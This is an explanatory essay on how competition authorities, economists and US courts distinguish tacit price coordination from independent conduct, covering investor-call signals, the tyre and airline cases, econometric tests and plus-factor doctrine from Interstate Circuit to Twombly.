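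The US Department of Justice sued the Airline Tariff Publishing Company and eight airlines in December 1992. The airlines admitted no violation, but under settlements that a court finished approving in 1994, they could no longer use the company's system to announce most fare increases in advance. In *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?* (2010), the economist Amalia Miller found that fares fell during the investigation but rose again after the settlement. The airlines may have found another way to coordinate, or they may have been careful only during the investigation.

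Advance notices can also serve a legitimate purpose. Duquesne and Brosse, in *Pro-competitive rationale of public price announcements*, compare them to a barometer that informs customers and other suppliers about changing market conditions. Customers who learn of a price increase early enough can also buy before it takes effect. One way to distinguish legitimate notices from those used for coordination is to ask whether customers could rely on the announcement.

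In 2016 the European Commission accepted three-year commitments from 14 container shipping lines on how they announced prices, without finding an infringement. Several times a year, the lines had announced general rate increases, usually three to five weeks before they took effect. They gave the size of the increase but not the resulting price, and they often changed or dropped the increase later. The Commission was concerned that the announcements gave customers little useful information while letting the lines test one another's reactions. The lines agreed to list the main components of the total price, to publish prices no more than 31 days before they took effect, and to charge no more than the announced price. These commitments made the announcements much more useful to customers, but a line could still test an increase by announcing a high price and lowering it if no other line followed.

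The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors apply across industries. Under them, a firm that unilaterally makes a genuinely public announcement does not normally take part in a concerted practice. It may do so if rivals respond with their own announcements, particularly if the firms keep adjusting them in response to one another, because they could be negotiating. The Commission is less tolerant of statements about future prices that don't commit the firm to its customers.

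Business suppliers can raise final prices by coordinating on list prices, even when customers negotiate discounts. *Collusion Through Coordination of Announcements* (Harrington and Ye, 2019) models how this can work. Buyers can't see a seller's costs, so they treat its list price as a sign of them when deciding which sellers to invite to bid and the most they will pay. A buyer who thinks a product costs 40 to make might refuse to pay more than 50, for example, but one who thinks it costs 60 will have to offer more than 60. If all the sellers post high list prices, buyers bargain less aggressively and final prices rise, even though each seller sets its own final price. An investigator who looked only at final prices might see ordinary competition. The scheme presumably fails once buyers stop believing that list prices reflect costs.

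### Invitations on investor calls

Rivals can listen to a listed company's quarterly calls with financial analysts, or read the transcripts. In July 2004, the chief executive of Valassis, a US company that printed coupon booklets for newspapers, used such a call to propose ending a price war with its only competitor, News America. The chief executive said that Valassis would defend its existing customers but stop trying to take News America's, and would offer those customers nothing below a stated minimum price. The chief executive also said that Valassis would go back to fighting for market share if News America did not show similar restraint.

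The Federal Trade Commission did not allege that News America accepted Valassis's invitation to collude, so it could not use the Sherman Act's ban on agreements. It relied instead on its own statute, which forbids unfair methods of competition, and Valassis settled in 2006. Wood and Seelman, in *'Invitations To Collude' Targeted By US And EU Enforcement*, define an invitation to collude as an improper message telling a competitor that a firm is ready to coordinate on price, output or other important terms. The agencies pursue such messages partly because they can lead to agreements.

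U-Haul, a truck rental company, settled a similar case in 2010. The Commission alleged that U-Haul's chief executive had told local managers to raise their rates and then tell Budget, a rival, about the increase. On a call in February 2008, the chief executive said that U-Haul was trying to lead prices up, that it would hold its higher rates a while longer, and that it could accept Budget being about 3–5% cheaper.

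Both orders allowed the companies to keep telling investors much about their strategy. They imposed no fines, and customers cannot sue for damages under the Commission's statute. Companies accused of inviting rivals to collude have nearly always settled, so courts have had little chance to test the theory. Few executives are as explicit as these two were, and vaguer remarks are much harder to assess.

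### "Capacity discipline" at US airlines

For example, airline executives often spoke on investor calls of "capacity discipline", meaning roughly that airlines should not add seats faster than demand grew. Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2022), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, investigated whether legacy airlines, the older carriers with large national networks, used such remarks to coordinate. They applied text analysis to call transcripts from 2002 to 2016 to record which airlines discussed the idea and when, then compared these records with the number of seats each airline offered on each route.

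When all the legacy airlines on a route had discussed capacity discipline, they offered 2.02% fewer seats there, according to the economists' preferred estimate. The reduction appeared only when all of them were discussing it at the same time. This counts against the innocent explanation that each airline told investors about its own plans and then carried them out, because an airline doing that should have cut seats whether or not its rivals had mentioned the subject.

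This is the best statistical evidence that public remarks of this kind can matter, but it does not show that they caused the cuts. Airlines may all choose to talk about discipline when they expect weak demand on the routes they share. Shareholders could also have produced the pattern by pressing every airline for restraint in the same quarter. Aryal and colleagues treated each pair of airports as a market, and their result did not hold up when they used pairs of cities instead. This weakens the evidence, because many travellers will use any of several airports near a city. The effect is also modest compared with the three-firm example, in which full coordination reduces output by a third.

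The finding is a little surprising because communication in Andres's experiments raised prices only when it was very explicit. But airline managers had known one another for years and could watch every rival's schedule, so a vague phrase may have been enough for them.

### Tyre makers and the case for candour

Courts in the United States and Europe have recently had to decide how much weight to give such remarks by the same group of tyre makers as evidence of coordination. In the United States, buyers alleged that Bridgestone, Michelin, Goodyear and three others had used investor calls to coordinate about 41 price increases between 2020 and 2023. Average prices of replacement tyres rose by 21.4% in that period. The buyers cited dozens of remarks. In May 2020, for instance, Nokian's chief executive said that if everybody in the industry was "sensible", prices would not fall as much as raw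 material costs implied. In August 2021, a Bridgestone executive said that other manufacturers were "feeling this same wind" to raise prices.

The US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio dismissed the complaints in *In re Passenger Vehicle Replacement Tires Antitrust Litigation* (2025). Chief Judge Sara Lioi found that the remarks described market trends, past events or a company's own general strategy, or answered analysts' questions. The buyers had misquoted some of them, writing that Bridgestone's chief executive said competitors "have to do the same" when the transcript had "have had to do the same". Goodyear had said that its prices had risen significantly more than its rivals' prices, which suggested, if anything, that the companies were not moving together. The buyers also claimed that the tyre makers had monitored one another through data services, but did not explain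 what private information the companies had exchanged or why they would need it to check prices that were presumably public.

More broadly, Lioi worried that liability would create "an antitrust minefield for publicly traded companies". Investors want to know whether a company can pass on higher costs, and US rules require it to disclose known trends that are likely to affect its revenue. If executives could be sued whenever a rival later did what they had predicted, they would say less, and shareholders and the public would be worse informed. The same worry applies outside investor calls, for example to AI executives who comment on the pace of their industry.

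There are good replies to this argument, but they don't remove the difficulty. The disclosure rule the court cited covers written reports, and US securities law does not require companies to hold investor calls, although the tyre buyers did not dispute the point. No rule requires a company to tell a rival what it will do if the rival raises prices, as Valassis did. A ban on conditional offers would therefore do investors little harm, but it would miss much of the information that helps rivals coordinate. When only three firms supply a market, a truthful, unconditional forecast of one firm's output may be all the other two need to coordinate, and investors have a legitimate interest in that forecast.

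The type of decision being announced also matters. Lioi contrasted the tyre case with a suit against US chicken producers, in which the court had found it made "little economic sense" for them to announce production cuts in advance without a conspiracy. A company can quickly reverse a price increase if no rival follows, but it can't easily reopen a plant or rehire its workers. By this reasoning, memory makers' remarks about supply deserve closer attention than tyre makers' remarks about prices. The inference of collusion is weaker in a slump, when a company may have good reason to cut output alone.

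Lioi pointed to a case about airline baggage fees in which the statements were more suggestive. AirTran had said publicly that it was ready to charge for a first checked bag but would prefer not to go first, and that it would strongly consider a fee if Delta introduced one. Less than two weeks later, Delta announced a $15 fee. A week after that, AirTran announced the same fee with the same starting date. The airlines still won at summary judgment.

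On 31 March 2026, Judge Lioi refused to let the tyre buyers file new complaints. The judge found that the buyers still described conduct "more likely explained by, lawful, independent action", according to MLex's *Purchasers denied another chance in US tire price-fixing case* (2026). The decision ended all the cases in that court, according to WSGR, the law firm that defended Continental.

The European Commission raided Michelin and several other tyre makers on 30 January 2024 because it was concerned that they had coordinated prices, "including via public communications" (*Commission carries out unannounced antitrust inspections in the tyres sector*, Commission statement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles). That June it also raided a consultancy that it suspected of helping to arrange or encourage the coordination (*Commission carries out further unannounced antitrust inspections in tyres sector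 cartel investigation*, European Commission, 2024).

Michelin challenged the raid, and the case revealed how the Commission had chosen its target. Officials had assembled hundreds of thousands of call transcripts from many industries, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*. They searched for 100 two-word phrases about business strategy and 400 about what competitors were doing or would do. Tyres stood out, so officials read the transcripts of the main manufacturers' calls themselves and found phrases such as "we want to send a signal".

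The law firm Ashurst explains that Michelin objected that other industries might have scored just as highly, and that its managers could not have planned remarks they made in reply to analysts. In July 2025 the EU's General Court largely upheld the raid. It accepted that the remarks might be ordinary answers to analysts, but held that a plausible suspicion was enough to let the Commission check. The timing supported that suspicion because, according to Cartel Damage Claims' *Fear of talking* (2025), statements discouraging price cuts had coincided with falling input costs. Lower costs would normally give each firm a reason to charge less, so a common shock does not easily explain why managers were arguing against price cuts.

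The court did annul the raid decision for the period before 16 January 2019, for which the Commission had too little evidence. The Commission therefore cannot use documents from that period, according to European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025). Michelin said it did not intend to appeal, the journal reported in *Michelin welcomes EU court ruling in antitrust case* (2025).

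The American and European rulings are compatible because the courts were deciding different questions. The US buyers had to plausibly allege a conspiracy before they could demand any internal documents, whereas the Commission needed only reasonable grounds for suspicion to search for them. It is still unknown whether the Commission found anything. Its investigation appeared to be open in December 2026, nearly three years after the first raids, and it had announced no charges against any tyre maker.

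## Economic tests that separate coordination from independent choice

Remarks on investor calls may make an investigator suspicious of the tyre makers, but they don't show whether drivers paid too much. To find out, an economist has to estimate what the tyre makers would have charged if each had considered only its own profit. This estimate is called a counterfactual, and most tests of coordination are ways of constructing one.

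### Demand, cost and conduct

A price can rise because demand is stronger, because costs are higher or because firms are competing less, which economists call a change in conduct. An outsider usually sees only prices and quantities, which several combinations of demand, costs and conduct can explain equally well. This is the identification problem, and the ambiguous price of 70 in the earlier example illustrates it.

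One solution is to find a change that competing and coordinating firms would respond to differently. Suppose the buyers in that example become less sensitive to price. They would still buy 30 units at a price of 70, but each unit sellers withhold now raises the price by 2 instead of 1.

| Marginal cost | Conduct that explains the old price of 70 | θ | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Perfect competition | 0 | 70 |
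| 60 | Three short-sighted rivals | 1/3 | 77.5 |
| 40 | Monopoly, or full coordination | 1 | 85 |

The more output the firms were already holding back, the more they gain when buyers become less sensitive to price. An economist who saw the price go to 85 could infer full coordination without knowing the firms' costs, as long as those costs hadn't changed at the same time.

The symbol θ is the conduct parameter. It comes from the formula

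(price − marginal cost)/price = θ/ε,

where ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The left-hand side is the markup. A high markup can therefore mean that firms are coordinating (a high θ) or only that buyers have few alternatives (a low ε), so an error in measuring demand becomes an error in measuring conduct.

### Price wars on American railways

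In the 1880s, grain could travel from Chicago to the East Coast by ship or by rail, but ice closed the Great Lakes to ships for several months a year. The closures changed demand for rail transport independently of how the railways set their prices. *A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) used them to study the Joint Executive Committee, a railway cartel that operated openly because cartels were still legal.

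Porter had the official rates and tonnage for 328 weeks. Newspapers had reported when price wars occurred, but Porter doubted the reliability of these reports and treated whether the cartel was cooperating in a given week as unknown. The method fits two pricing rules to the data, one for weeks of cooperation and one for price wars, and calculates which rule more likely produced each week's price and quantity.

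Porter rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and cost explained all the price movements. About 28% of weeks were in price wars, according to a lecture on the paper by the MIT economist Glenn Ellison. The average freight rate was about 16 cents per hundred pounds in those weeks and 28 cents in the others. At the start of the first price war, the rate fell from 35 cents to 16 in one week, and the cost of hauling grain could hardly have halved that fast.

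Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, checked this result against an 1893 US Senate report that recorded when the cartel kept to the recommended rate. It did so in 251 weeks. Their replication of Porter's method classified 246 weeks as cooperative, while the newspaper record gave only 203.

The method was less reliable for measuring how hard the railways were competing. Porter estimated the elasticity of demand at about 0.8. If the price wars drove rates down to marginal cost, this implies a θ of about 0.34 in the cooperative weeks. Three railways with no cartel would have produced the same value if each considered only its immediate profits, and the actual cartel had three to five members. In *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (1994), Ellison re-estimated the model to allow for unusually strong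 or weak demand lasting more than a week. The estimated elasticity rose to 1.8 and θ to about 0.85, close to the monopoly level. Without other records showing that these railways had a cartel, an economist who relied on the first elasticity might have cleared them.

### Markups on beer, cars and noodles

Miller and Weinberg (2017), in *Understanding the Price Effects of the MillerCoors Joint Venture*, tested the US beer market for coordination, although no cartel had been announced there. In June 2008 Miller and Coors, the second- and third-largest brewers, combined their American businesses. The inflation-adjusted prices of their leading beers, after falling slowly for seven years, then jumped by about 8%. A merged brewer has its own reason to raise prices, because some customers who give up one of its brands will switch to another that it owns. But the price of Bud Light rose by about as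 much, although its maker, Anheuser-Busch, had no part in the merger. The prices of the imported beers Corona and Heineken did not jump.

Miller and Weinberg used supermarket sales in 39 regions to estimate how drinkers switched between brands when prices changed, then calculated what each brewer would charge if it considered only its own profit. They tested Anheuser-Busch's prices because the merger had probably cut MillerCoors' costs by an unknown amount. When Miller Lite becomes more expensive, some of its drinkers switch to Bud Light, so Anheuser-Busch had reason to raise its price somewhat even without coordinating. But the actual increase was larger than this would explain. According to an earlier version of the study, *The Market Power Effects of a Merger* (2016), Anheuser-Busch's costs would have had to rise by 13% to account for the increase without coordination, and its public documents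 showed no sign of such a rise.

In the best-fitting model, each of the two brewers set its prices after the merger as if it received 26% of the other's profits, although they did not actually share profits. The figure measures how much competition had softened, and it implies prices 6–8% higher than if the two had continued to compete as before.

This calculation assumes that hidden changes in costs and demand were, on average, the same for Anheuser-Busch as for the importers of Corona and Heineken. That may not hold in a recession, when some drinkers may have switched from imported to domestic beer. Miller and Weinberg note that the recession might have made coordination easier, although prices stayed high in the recovery. They also mention a theory in which each brewer prices a little high to make its rival think its own costs are high. Guler found in *Seasonal Price Effects of Mergers*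 that the merger raised prices more when demand was low. This gives some further support to coordination, because it fits the theory that coordination is easiest in a slump.

Estimating how buyers switch between dozens of brands takes a lot of data and many assumptions. In *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025, revised November 2026), Hong, Kim and Kim propose a test that avoids this step. Suppose a company sells two cars and improves one of them. It can charge slightly more for the other, because some of the buyers it loses will choose the improved car. If a rival improves its car instead, the company has to keep its price down. But if the two companies are colluding, each will treat an improvement in the other's car like one in its own. The economists therefore run two price regressions, one grouping each firm's products separately and the other grouping the suspected partners'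 products together, and compare how well they fit.

In the South Korean car market, the test indicated that brands with the same parent company set prices jointly but that separate companies did not collude. It also detected no collusion among instant noodle makers in the 2010s, though the Korea Fair Trade Commission continued to suspect it. The test would be poorly suited to memory chips because it requires firms that set prices and each sell several differentiated products, at a marginal cost that doesn't vary with output. It can also give a false positive when firms share suppliers.

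### Petrol stations in Perth

*Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) traces coordination among petrol stations in Perth, Western Australia, from its beginning, which is rarely possible. Every station must tell the state government its next day's price by 2 pm and then charge that price for 24 hours. The government publishes all the prices, so Byrne and de Roos could collect 1.6 million of them, covering 14 years.

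Perth's petrol prices move in cycles: they rise sharply, then fall through days of small cuts. Before April 2009 the increases came on various days of the week, and a cycle could last from 7 to 35 days. Then BP, which had the most stations, began raising its prices every Wednesday, and the other chains followed on Thursday. This pattern broke down later that year when Caltex switched to Fridays. In one week of March 2010, BP skipped its Wednesday increase and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday instead. The next week BP went back to leading on Wednesday, and Caltex, Woolworths and Coles all raised theirs on Thursday.

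About ten weeks later, BP again waited until Thursday to raise its prices. Woolworths and Coles did not raise theirs that day, so they evidently still needed a leader. BP resumed its Wednesday increases, tried waiting until Thursday five more times, and stopped leading in August 2012, when the chains could all raise prices on Thursday without a leader. Between increases, most stations of the large chains had settled on cutting prices by exactly 2 cents a litre a day.

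Perth's average retail margin was 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 and 10.01 cents afterwards. Coordination did not cause all of that increase, because margins were also rising in other Australian cities. Perth's margin rose by 3.49 cents relative to those cities in the economists' main estimate, and by as little as 1 cent when they used a longer comparison period. Both estimates are evidence that something changed in Perth, but a court would calculate very different damages from them.

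Byrne and de Roos interpret BP's price changes as messages to its rivals, and the experiments are hard to explain in any other way. However, the researchers could not rule out telephone calls between retailers. Petrol retailers in Quebec made up to 65 calls in a day to coordinate one price increase, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*.

### Screens and false alarms

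A competition authority can't study every market closely, so it may start with a screen, a simple statistic that it can calculate for many markets to decide which to investigate. Some screens look for unusually steady prices or market shares, on the reasoning that coordinating firms change their prices less readily and take fewer customers from one another.

In Perth, the results depend heavily on the choice of statistic. The standard deviation of the daily margin, a measure of how much it varies, rose slightly after March 2010, from 4.19 to 4.68 cents, so a search for steadier margins would not have detected the change. As a fraction of the average margin, the standard deviation fell from 0.86 to 0.47, which might have raised suspicion, but only because the average had doubled. The similarity between chains was a better clue. From March 2010 to August 2012, BP's median Thursday price was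 identical to Caltex's in 95% of weeks. Even so, competing stations with the same wholesale costs and a public list of everyone's prices might match each other often.

Stable market shares would not have distinguished the two periods in Perth, because each chain's share of stations was stable both before and after the change. Shares were not very informative about the railways either, even though the cartel employed people to count each company's grain wagons. Ellison found only marginal evidence that a price war became more likely after one railway won an unusually large share, and Mariuzzo and Walsh found none. Unexpected increases in New York grain prices predicted price wars better.

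Any screen that covers many markets will produce false alarms. Suppose firms coordinate in 20 markets out of 1,000, and a screen flags 80% of those markets and 5% of the rest. It would flag 16 coordinated markets and 49 competitive ones, so about three-quarters of the resulting investigations would be of competitive markets. An authority may accept that when it is deciding where to look, as the Commission was when it searched call transcripts for suspicious phrases, but a flag is far from enough to prove a case.

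### Would the move pay alone?

Firms can also coordinate on what they make. In a 2017 study of premium ice cream that Hong and colleagues summarise, Sullivan found that Ben & Jerry's and Häagen-Dazs behaved as if they fully coordinated both their prices and their choice of products. Memory makers make a similar choice when they decide how much production to move from ordinary DRAM to HBM (high bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM in artificial intelligence accelerators). One way to test such a decision is to compare what a firm would earn from it if rivals left their production unchanged with what it would earn if they made the same move.

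The numbers in this example are invented. Three identical chip makers each have ten production lines. Every line makes ordinary memory and earns 20 a quarter. Each firm can move two lines to a premium chip that earns 25 per line. Each time a firm does this, ordinary memory becomes scarcer, and every line still making it, at any firm, earns 2 more. A firm that moves also pays an extra cost each quarter because the premium chip is harder to make. The table shows one firm's quarterly profit if this cost is 10 and if it is 40.

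| Rivals that move | Firm stays | Firm moves, extra cost 10 | Firm moves, extra cost 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 216 | 186 |
| One | 220 | 232 | 202 |
| Both | 240 | 248 | 218 |

If the extra cost is 10, the firm earns more by moving, whatever its rivals do. All three will move, so the output of ordinary memory will fall by a fifth and its price will rise. Buyers will see three suppliers cut back the same product at about the same time and profit from the shortage, even though each firm simply did what was best for itself.

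If the extra cost is 40, a firm that moves alone reduces its profit from 200 to 186. If all three move, each earns 218, so all of them gain from a joint move. But each would earn even more, 240, if it stayed while the other two moved. Three short-sighted firms would therefore all keep making ordinary memory. If all three move, an economist who is sure of the numbers can reject the explanation that each was pursuing its own immediate profit.

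That does not prove that they agreed to move, because each firm may expect that if it moves back, the others will too. By the condition for repeated games given earlier, this expectation is enough to keep each firm from moving back if the discount factor δ is at least (240 − 218)/(240 − 200) = 0.55, which most firms would easily meet.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the extra cost. Below 18, moving is profitable whatever the rivals do. Between 18 and 26, one or two of the firms would move and the rest would not. Between 26 and 58, moving is profitable only if the rivals move too, and above 58 even a joint move loses money. Outsiders seldom know such a figure to within 10 or 20 units, and the relevant figure is the cost managers expected when they made the decision, which may be quite different from the actual cost. A firm might also accept an early loss to win an important customer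 or learn a difficult process. These uncertainties matter in court because US judges may treat an act against a firm's own interest as a sign of agreement.

### What internal records add

At best, most of these tests let an economist reject the idea that each firm considered only its own short-term profit. They cannot show whether the firms agreed, because tacit coordination and a secret agreement can produce the same figures. Economists know that the railways had an agreement because the cartel was legal and announced its rates. Porter's statistics added an estimate of when the cartel broke down.

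Internal documents can show what managers believed about their rivals. According to company papers made public in later litigation, Anheuser-Busch's pricing first aimed to get rivals to follow its lead as fully as possible, and in later years aimed at "improving competitor conduct". A firm that took its rivals' prices as given would have no reason to pursue either aim. Miller and Weinberg treat these papers as support for coordination but warn that such documents need careful interpretation. A price leader could have written them without speaking to a competitor. Levenstein, in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion*, used the surviving records of a bromine cartel that operated before the First World War and found that the participants' beliefs and expectations, which price data can reveal only indirectly, were important to its success.

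Documents can also contain figures that outsiders lack. In the chip example, a board paper might record whether managers expected the extra cost to be 10 or 40, and whether their profit forecast assumed that both rivals would move as well. If it did, an investigator would want to know why. The managers may have inferred this from the rivals' public statements, which would suggest tacit coordination, or someone at a rival may have told them privately, which would be evidence of an agreement.

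## How United States courts infer an agreement from parallel conduct

Buyers who suspect a cartel have no access to its members' board papers when they file suit, and those papers may not record an agreement anyway. US courts therefore allow plaintiffs to prove an agreement through circumstantial evidence. Over about seventy years, the Supreme Court worked out what plaintiffs must show beyond parallel conduct.

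### From cinemas to telephone companies

In 1934 the manager of a Texas chain of first-run cinemas wrote to eight film distributors, which together supplied about three-quarters of the country's leading films. The letter demanded that they stop later-run cinemas from charging less than 25 cents in the evening for films the chain had shown first, or from showing those films in double bills. It named all eight recipients, so each distributor knew that the others had received it. The distributors imposed the restrictions in several Texas cities, although no direct evidence showed that they had discussed the plan with one another.

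In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a finding that eight film distributors had conspired. A distributor that imposed the restrictions alone risked losing the later-run cinemas' business, but all eight could expect higher profits if they acted together. The restrictions were also a radical change from past practice, and the distributors had not called the executives responsible to testify. The Court added that an unlawful conspiracy did not require an agreement among the distributors, as long as each had joined the plan knowing that it called for concerted action.

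The Court used similarly broad language in *American Tobacco Co. v. United States* (1946), writing that a conspiracy needs no formal agreement, only "a unity of purpose or a common design and understanding" or a meeting of minds. The question before it was a narrower one about monopolisation. On 23 June 1931, during the Depression, the maker of Camel cigarettes raised its list price from $6.40 to $6.85 per thousand, and its two main rivals matched it the same day, although leaf tobacco was unusually cheap and labour costs were falling. The jury that convicted the companies also heard that they would not bid at tobacco auctions unless all three were present.

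*Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) established that conscious parallelism is not illegal in itself, though the earlier rulings could reasonably have been read as making it nearly so. A new cinema in a Baltimore suburb asked the major distributors for first-run films, and every one refused, keeping those films for downtown cinemas. The jury accepted that each had decided alone, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand. A downtown cinema drew bigger audiences, so a distributor had good reason to prefer it whatever the other distributors did. In *Interstate Circuit*, by contrast, the restrictions made sense to each distributor only if the others imposed them too.

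*Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986) made it harder for plaintiffs to reach a jury. American television makers alleged that their Japanese rivals had conspired for two decades to sell at a loss in the United States, drive the American firms out, and then charge monopoly prices. The Court thought this made little economic sense, since the losses were certain and the later profits speculative. It held that plaintiffs need evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently to survive summary judgment. It worried that juries might mistake ordinary price cuts for a conspiracy, which would discourage firms from cutting prices. This concern is weaker when the alleged conspiracy raised prices, and some appeals courts have applied the test more leniently in those cases.

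These rulings concerned evidence. The Supreme Court did not decide what a complaint must contain until 2007, in a case about four regional telephone companies that had inherited AT&T's local monopolies. The companies allegedly controlled at least 90% of local service in the 48 contiguous states. A 1996 statute required them to share their networks with newcomers, so each could have entered the others' regions. None did so to any significant extent. Two subscribers sued on behalf of customers nationwide, alleging that the companies had agreed to obstruct newcomers and to stay out of one another's territories. The complaint quoted Qwest's chief executive as saying that a company could perhaps make easy money by entering another's territory, "but that doesn't make it right".

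Justice David Souter's majority opinion in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) held that a complaint must allege enough facts, if true, to make an agreement plausible. Parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy are not enough, because firms acting alone could have behaved in the same way. The alleged facts must create a reasonable expectation that internal documents and testimony will provide evidence of an agreement, but they need not make an agreement probable.

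The telephone customers failed this test. Each company had its own reason to obstruct newcomers, because the statute required it to lease them equipment at wholesale rates. Souter also saw a natural explanation for why the companies had not entered one another's regions. They had grown up as monopolies and were "sitting tight, expecting their neighbors to do the same thing". An economist would recognise this as tacit coordination, much like the territorial kind that Byford and Gans modelled, but it was a complete defence in a case under the Sherman Act.

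Souter's main practical concern was the cost of discovery, the exchange of evidence, which can be as much as 90% of the cost of a lawsuit. Companies might pay to settle even a weak case to avoid that expense. The dissenting justices thought trial judges could control it, for instance by first limiting discovery to whether a conspiracy existed. Souter replied that this alone would mean searching for an agreement between unspecified people at several huge companies over seven years. That is a fair reply, but victims of a well-hidden cartel may need the companies' documents to write a plausible complaint, and under the ruling they can't obtain those documents until they have written one.

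### Which plus factors carry weight

Courts decide whether a case goes beyond parallel conduct by looking for additional facts, called plus factors. Such a fact helps the plaintiff only if it is more common among firms that agreed than among firms that didn't. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases of parallel conduct, 200 involve an agreement. A judge who knows nothing else about a case should therefore put the chance of an agreement at 20%.

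| Fact | Agreements with this fact | Other cases with this fact | Chance of agreement, given the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common everywhere | 180 of 200 (90%) | 640 of 800 (80%) | 180/820 = 22% |
| Rare, but rarer without agreement | 60 of 200 (30%) | 24 of 800 (3%) | 60/84 = 71% |

The common fact appears in nine out of ten agreements but is very weak evidence of one. Five independent facts like it would raise the chance of an agreement only from 20% to 31%. The rare fact is missing from most agreements, so its absence lowers the chance only from 20% to about 15%, but one instance of it makes an agreement more likely than not. Nobody knows the true percentages in a real market, and judges don't do this arithmetic, but it helps explain why they so often set aside long lists of suspicious circumstances.

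Most facts about market structure do little to distinguish an agreement from tacit coordination. Plaintiffs usually point to a small number of sellers, standard products, high barriers to entry and buyers who keep buying when prices rise. These conditions make an agreement easier to run, but they also help firms coordinate without one. They tend to occur together, so a judge who treated them as separate pieces of evidence would be counting nearly the same thing several times. In a market with only two sellers, concentration might even make an agreement less likely, since the firms may have little need of one. A shared motive to raise prices is even weaker evidence of an agreement, because almost every firm has that motive.

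Membership of a trade association is weak evidence on its own, for the same reason. Souter mocked the idea that a manufacturer should have to hire lawyers because a competitor in the same guild charged the same price. Courts give much more weight to what rivals told each other at the meetings. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived Flextronics' suit against inductor makers in 2023 partly because Flextronics alleged that they had exchanged confidential plans, according to Hausfeld's *Recent Ninth Circuit decision illustrates what it takes to satisfy the Twombly*. Private messages about future prices are among the best evidence a plaintiff can have because a firm acting alone has little reason to send them, though some firms do so without reaching an agreement.

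Evidence of concealment can be nearly as strong, provided the managers were hiding contacts with rivals and not something merely embarrassing. An earlier conviction for price fixing is harder to interpret. It shows that the managers were once willing to break the law and knew whom to call. But in Fonseca and Normann's experiment, players kept prices high after they could no longer talk to each other, so a past cartel also makes later tacit coordination more likely.

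Souter accepted that parallel conduct would make a conspiracy plausible without much else if, for example, several rivals made "complex and historically unprecedented changes in pricing structure" at the same moment for no other discernible reason. Complexity matters because it makes a coincidence unlikely. If a price list has ten features, each with two sensible settings, two firms choosing independently would match on all ten only about once in a thousand times. Timing also matters, because a firm that waits a few weeks can copy its rival's published list without an agreement.

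### Acts against self-interest

A price leader always risks losing sales until its rivals follow, and in a concentrated market it may take that risk without any promise from them. Evidence that a firm would have lost money by acting alone is therefore not enough to show an agreement in such a market, though plaintiffs often argue that it is.

The Ninth Circuit dealt with this problem in *In re Musical Instruments and Equipment Antitrust Litigation* (2015). Guitar Center, the largest US chain of musical instrument shops, had pressed manufacturers such as Fender and Gibson to forbid shops from advertising below a minimum price. Buyers alleged that the manufacturers had agreed among themselves to comply, arguing that a manufacturer adopting such a policy alone would have lost sales to the others. The court found it unsurprising that several manufacturers would separately give in to a powerful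 customer. They had also done so over several years, which didn't suggest a common plan. The court held that only more extreme action against self-interest suggests an agreement, such as a move "so perilous in the absence of advance agreement" that no reasonable firm would make it.

The invented chip example from the section on economic tests shows why it matters how dangerous a lone move is. With an extra cost of 40, a firm that moved production to the premium chip alone saw its quarterly profit fall from 200 to 186, but if both rivals moved too, it earned 218. It therefore risked 14 to gain 18. If it could not reverse the decision, and expected its rivals either both to follow or both to stay put, it would move once it thought the chance of their following was above 14/32, or about 44%. A manager might become that confident by reading the rivals' public statements. If a lone move would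 have cost 100 instead of 14, the manager would have needed to be about 85% sure, and a private promise would have been much more valuable. If the firm could reverse the move cheaply after one quarter, it would need less confidence in either case.

The standard therefore makes economic sense, although it depends on a judge's estimate of risk before the companies have disclosed their forecasts. It also protects most of the price leadership that economists call tacit collusion. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit decided that memory makers' supply cuts were not risky enough to suggest a conspiracy, according to Paul Weiss' *Ninth Circuit Analyzes Parallel Conduct Allegations and Does Not Find “Something More”* (2022).

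When the Ninth Circuit revived the Flextronics suit, it held that a complaint need not contain facts that tend to exclude independent action. That is the test for summary judgment, which lawyers sometimes apply too early. As Hausfeld explains, a judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint should consider the plus factors individually and then together, and ask only whether they make an agreement plausible.

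### The text messaging case

The difference between the two stages decided a long dispute over text message prices. In 2005, US customers who paid per message were typically charged 5 cents, and some paid as little as 2. By late 2008, AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile had each raised the price to 20 cents. Customers sued, and the trial court dismissed their original complaint but accepted an amended one, according to its 2014 ruling in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*.

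The carriers appealed, and in 2010 the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, let the suit continue. The complaint alleged that the four companies sold 90% of US text messaging services, exchanged price information directly at trade association meetings, and belonged to a "leadership council" whose stated mission was to replace competition with "co-opetition". It also alleged that they raised prices while their costs were falling steeply, when a competing firm would usually be tempted to cut its price slightly and take business from the others. Most strikingly, they had allegedly all switched at once from varied, complicated pricing structures to a uniform one, then raised their prices by a third. That was close to Souter's example of a change that rivals would be unlikely to make independently. The court found the allegations plausible enough to justify looking for more evidence,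 but did not decide whether they would prove a conspiracy if true.

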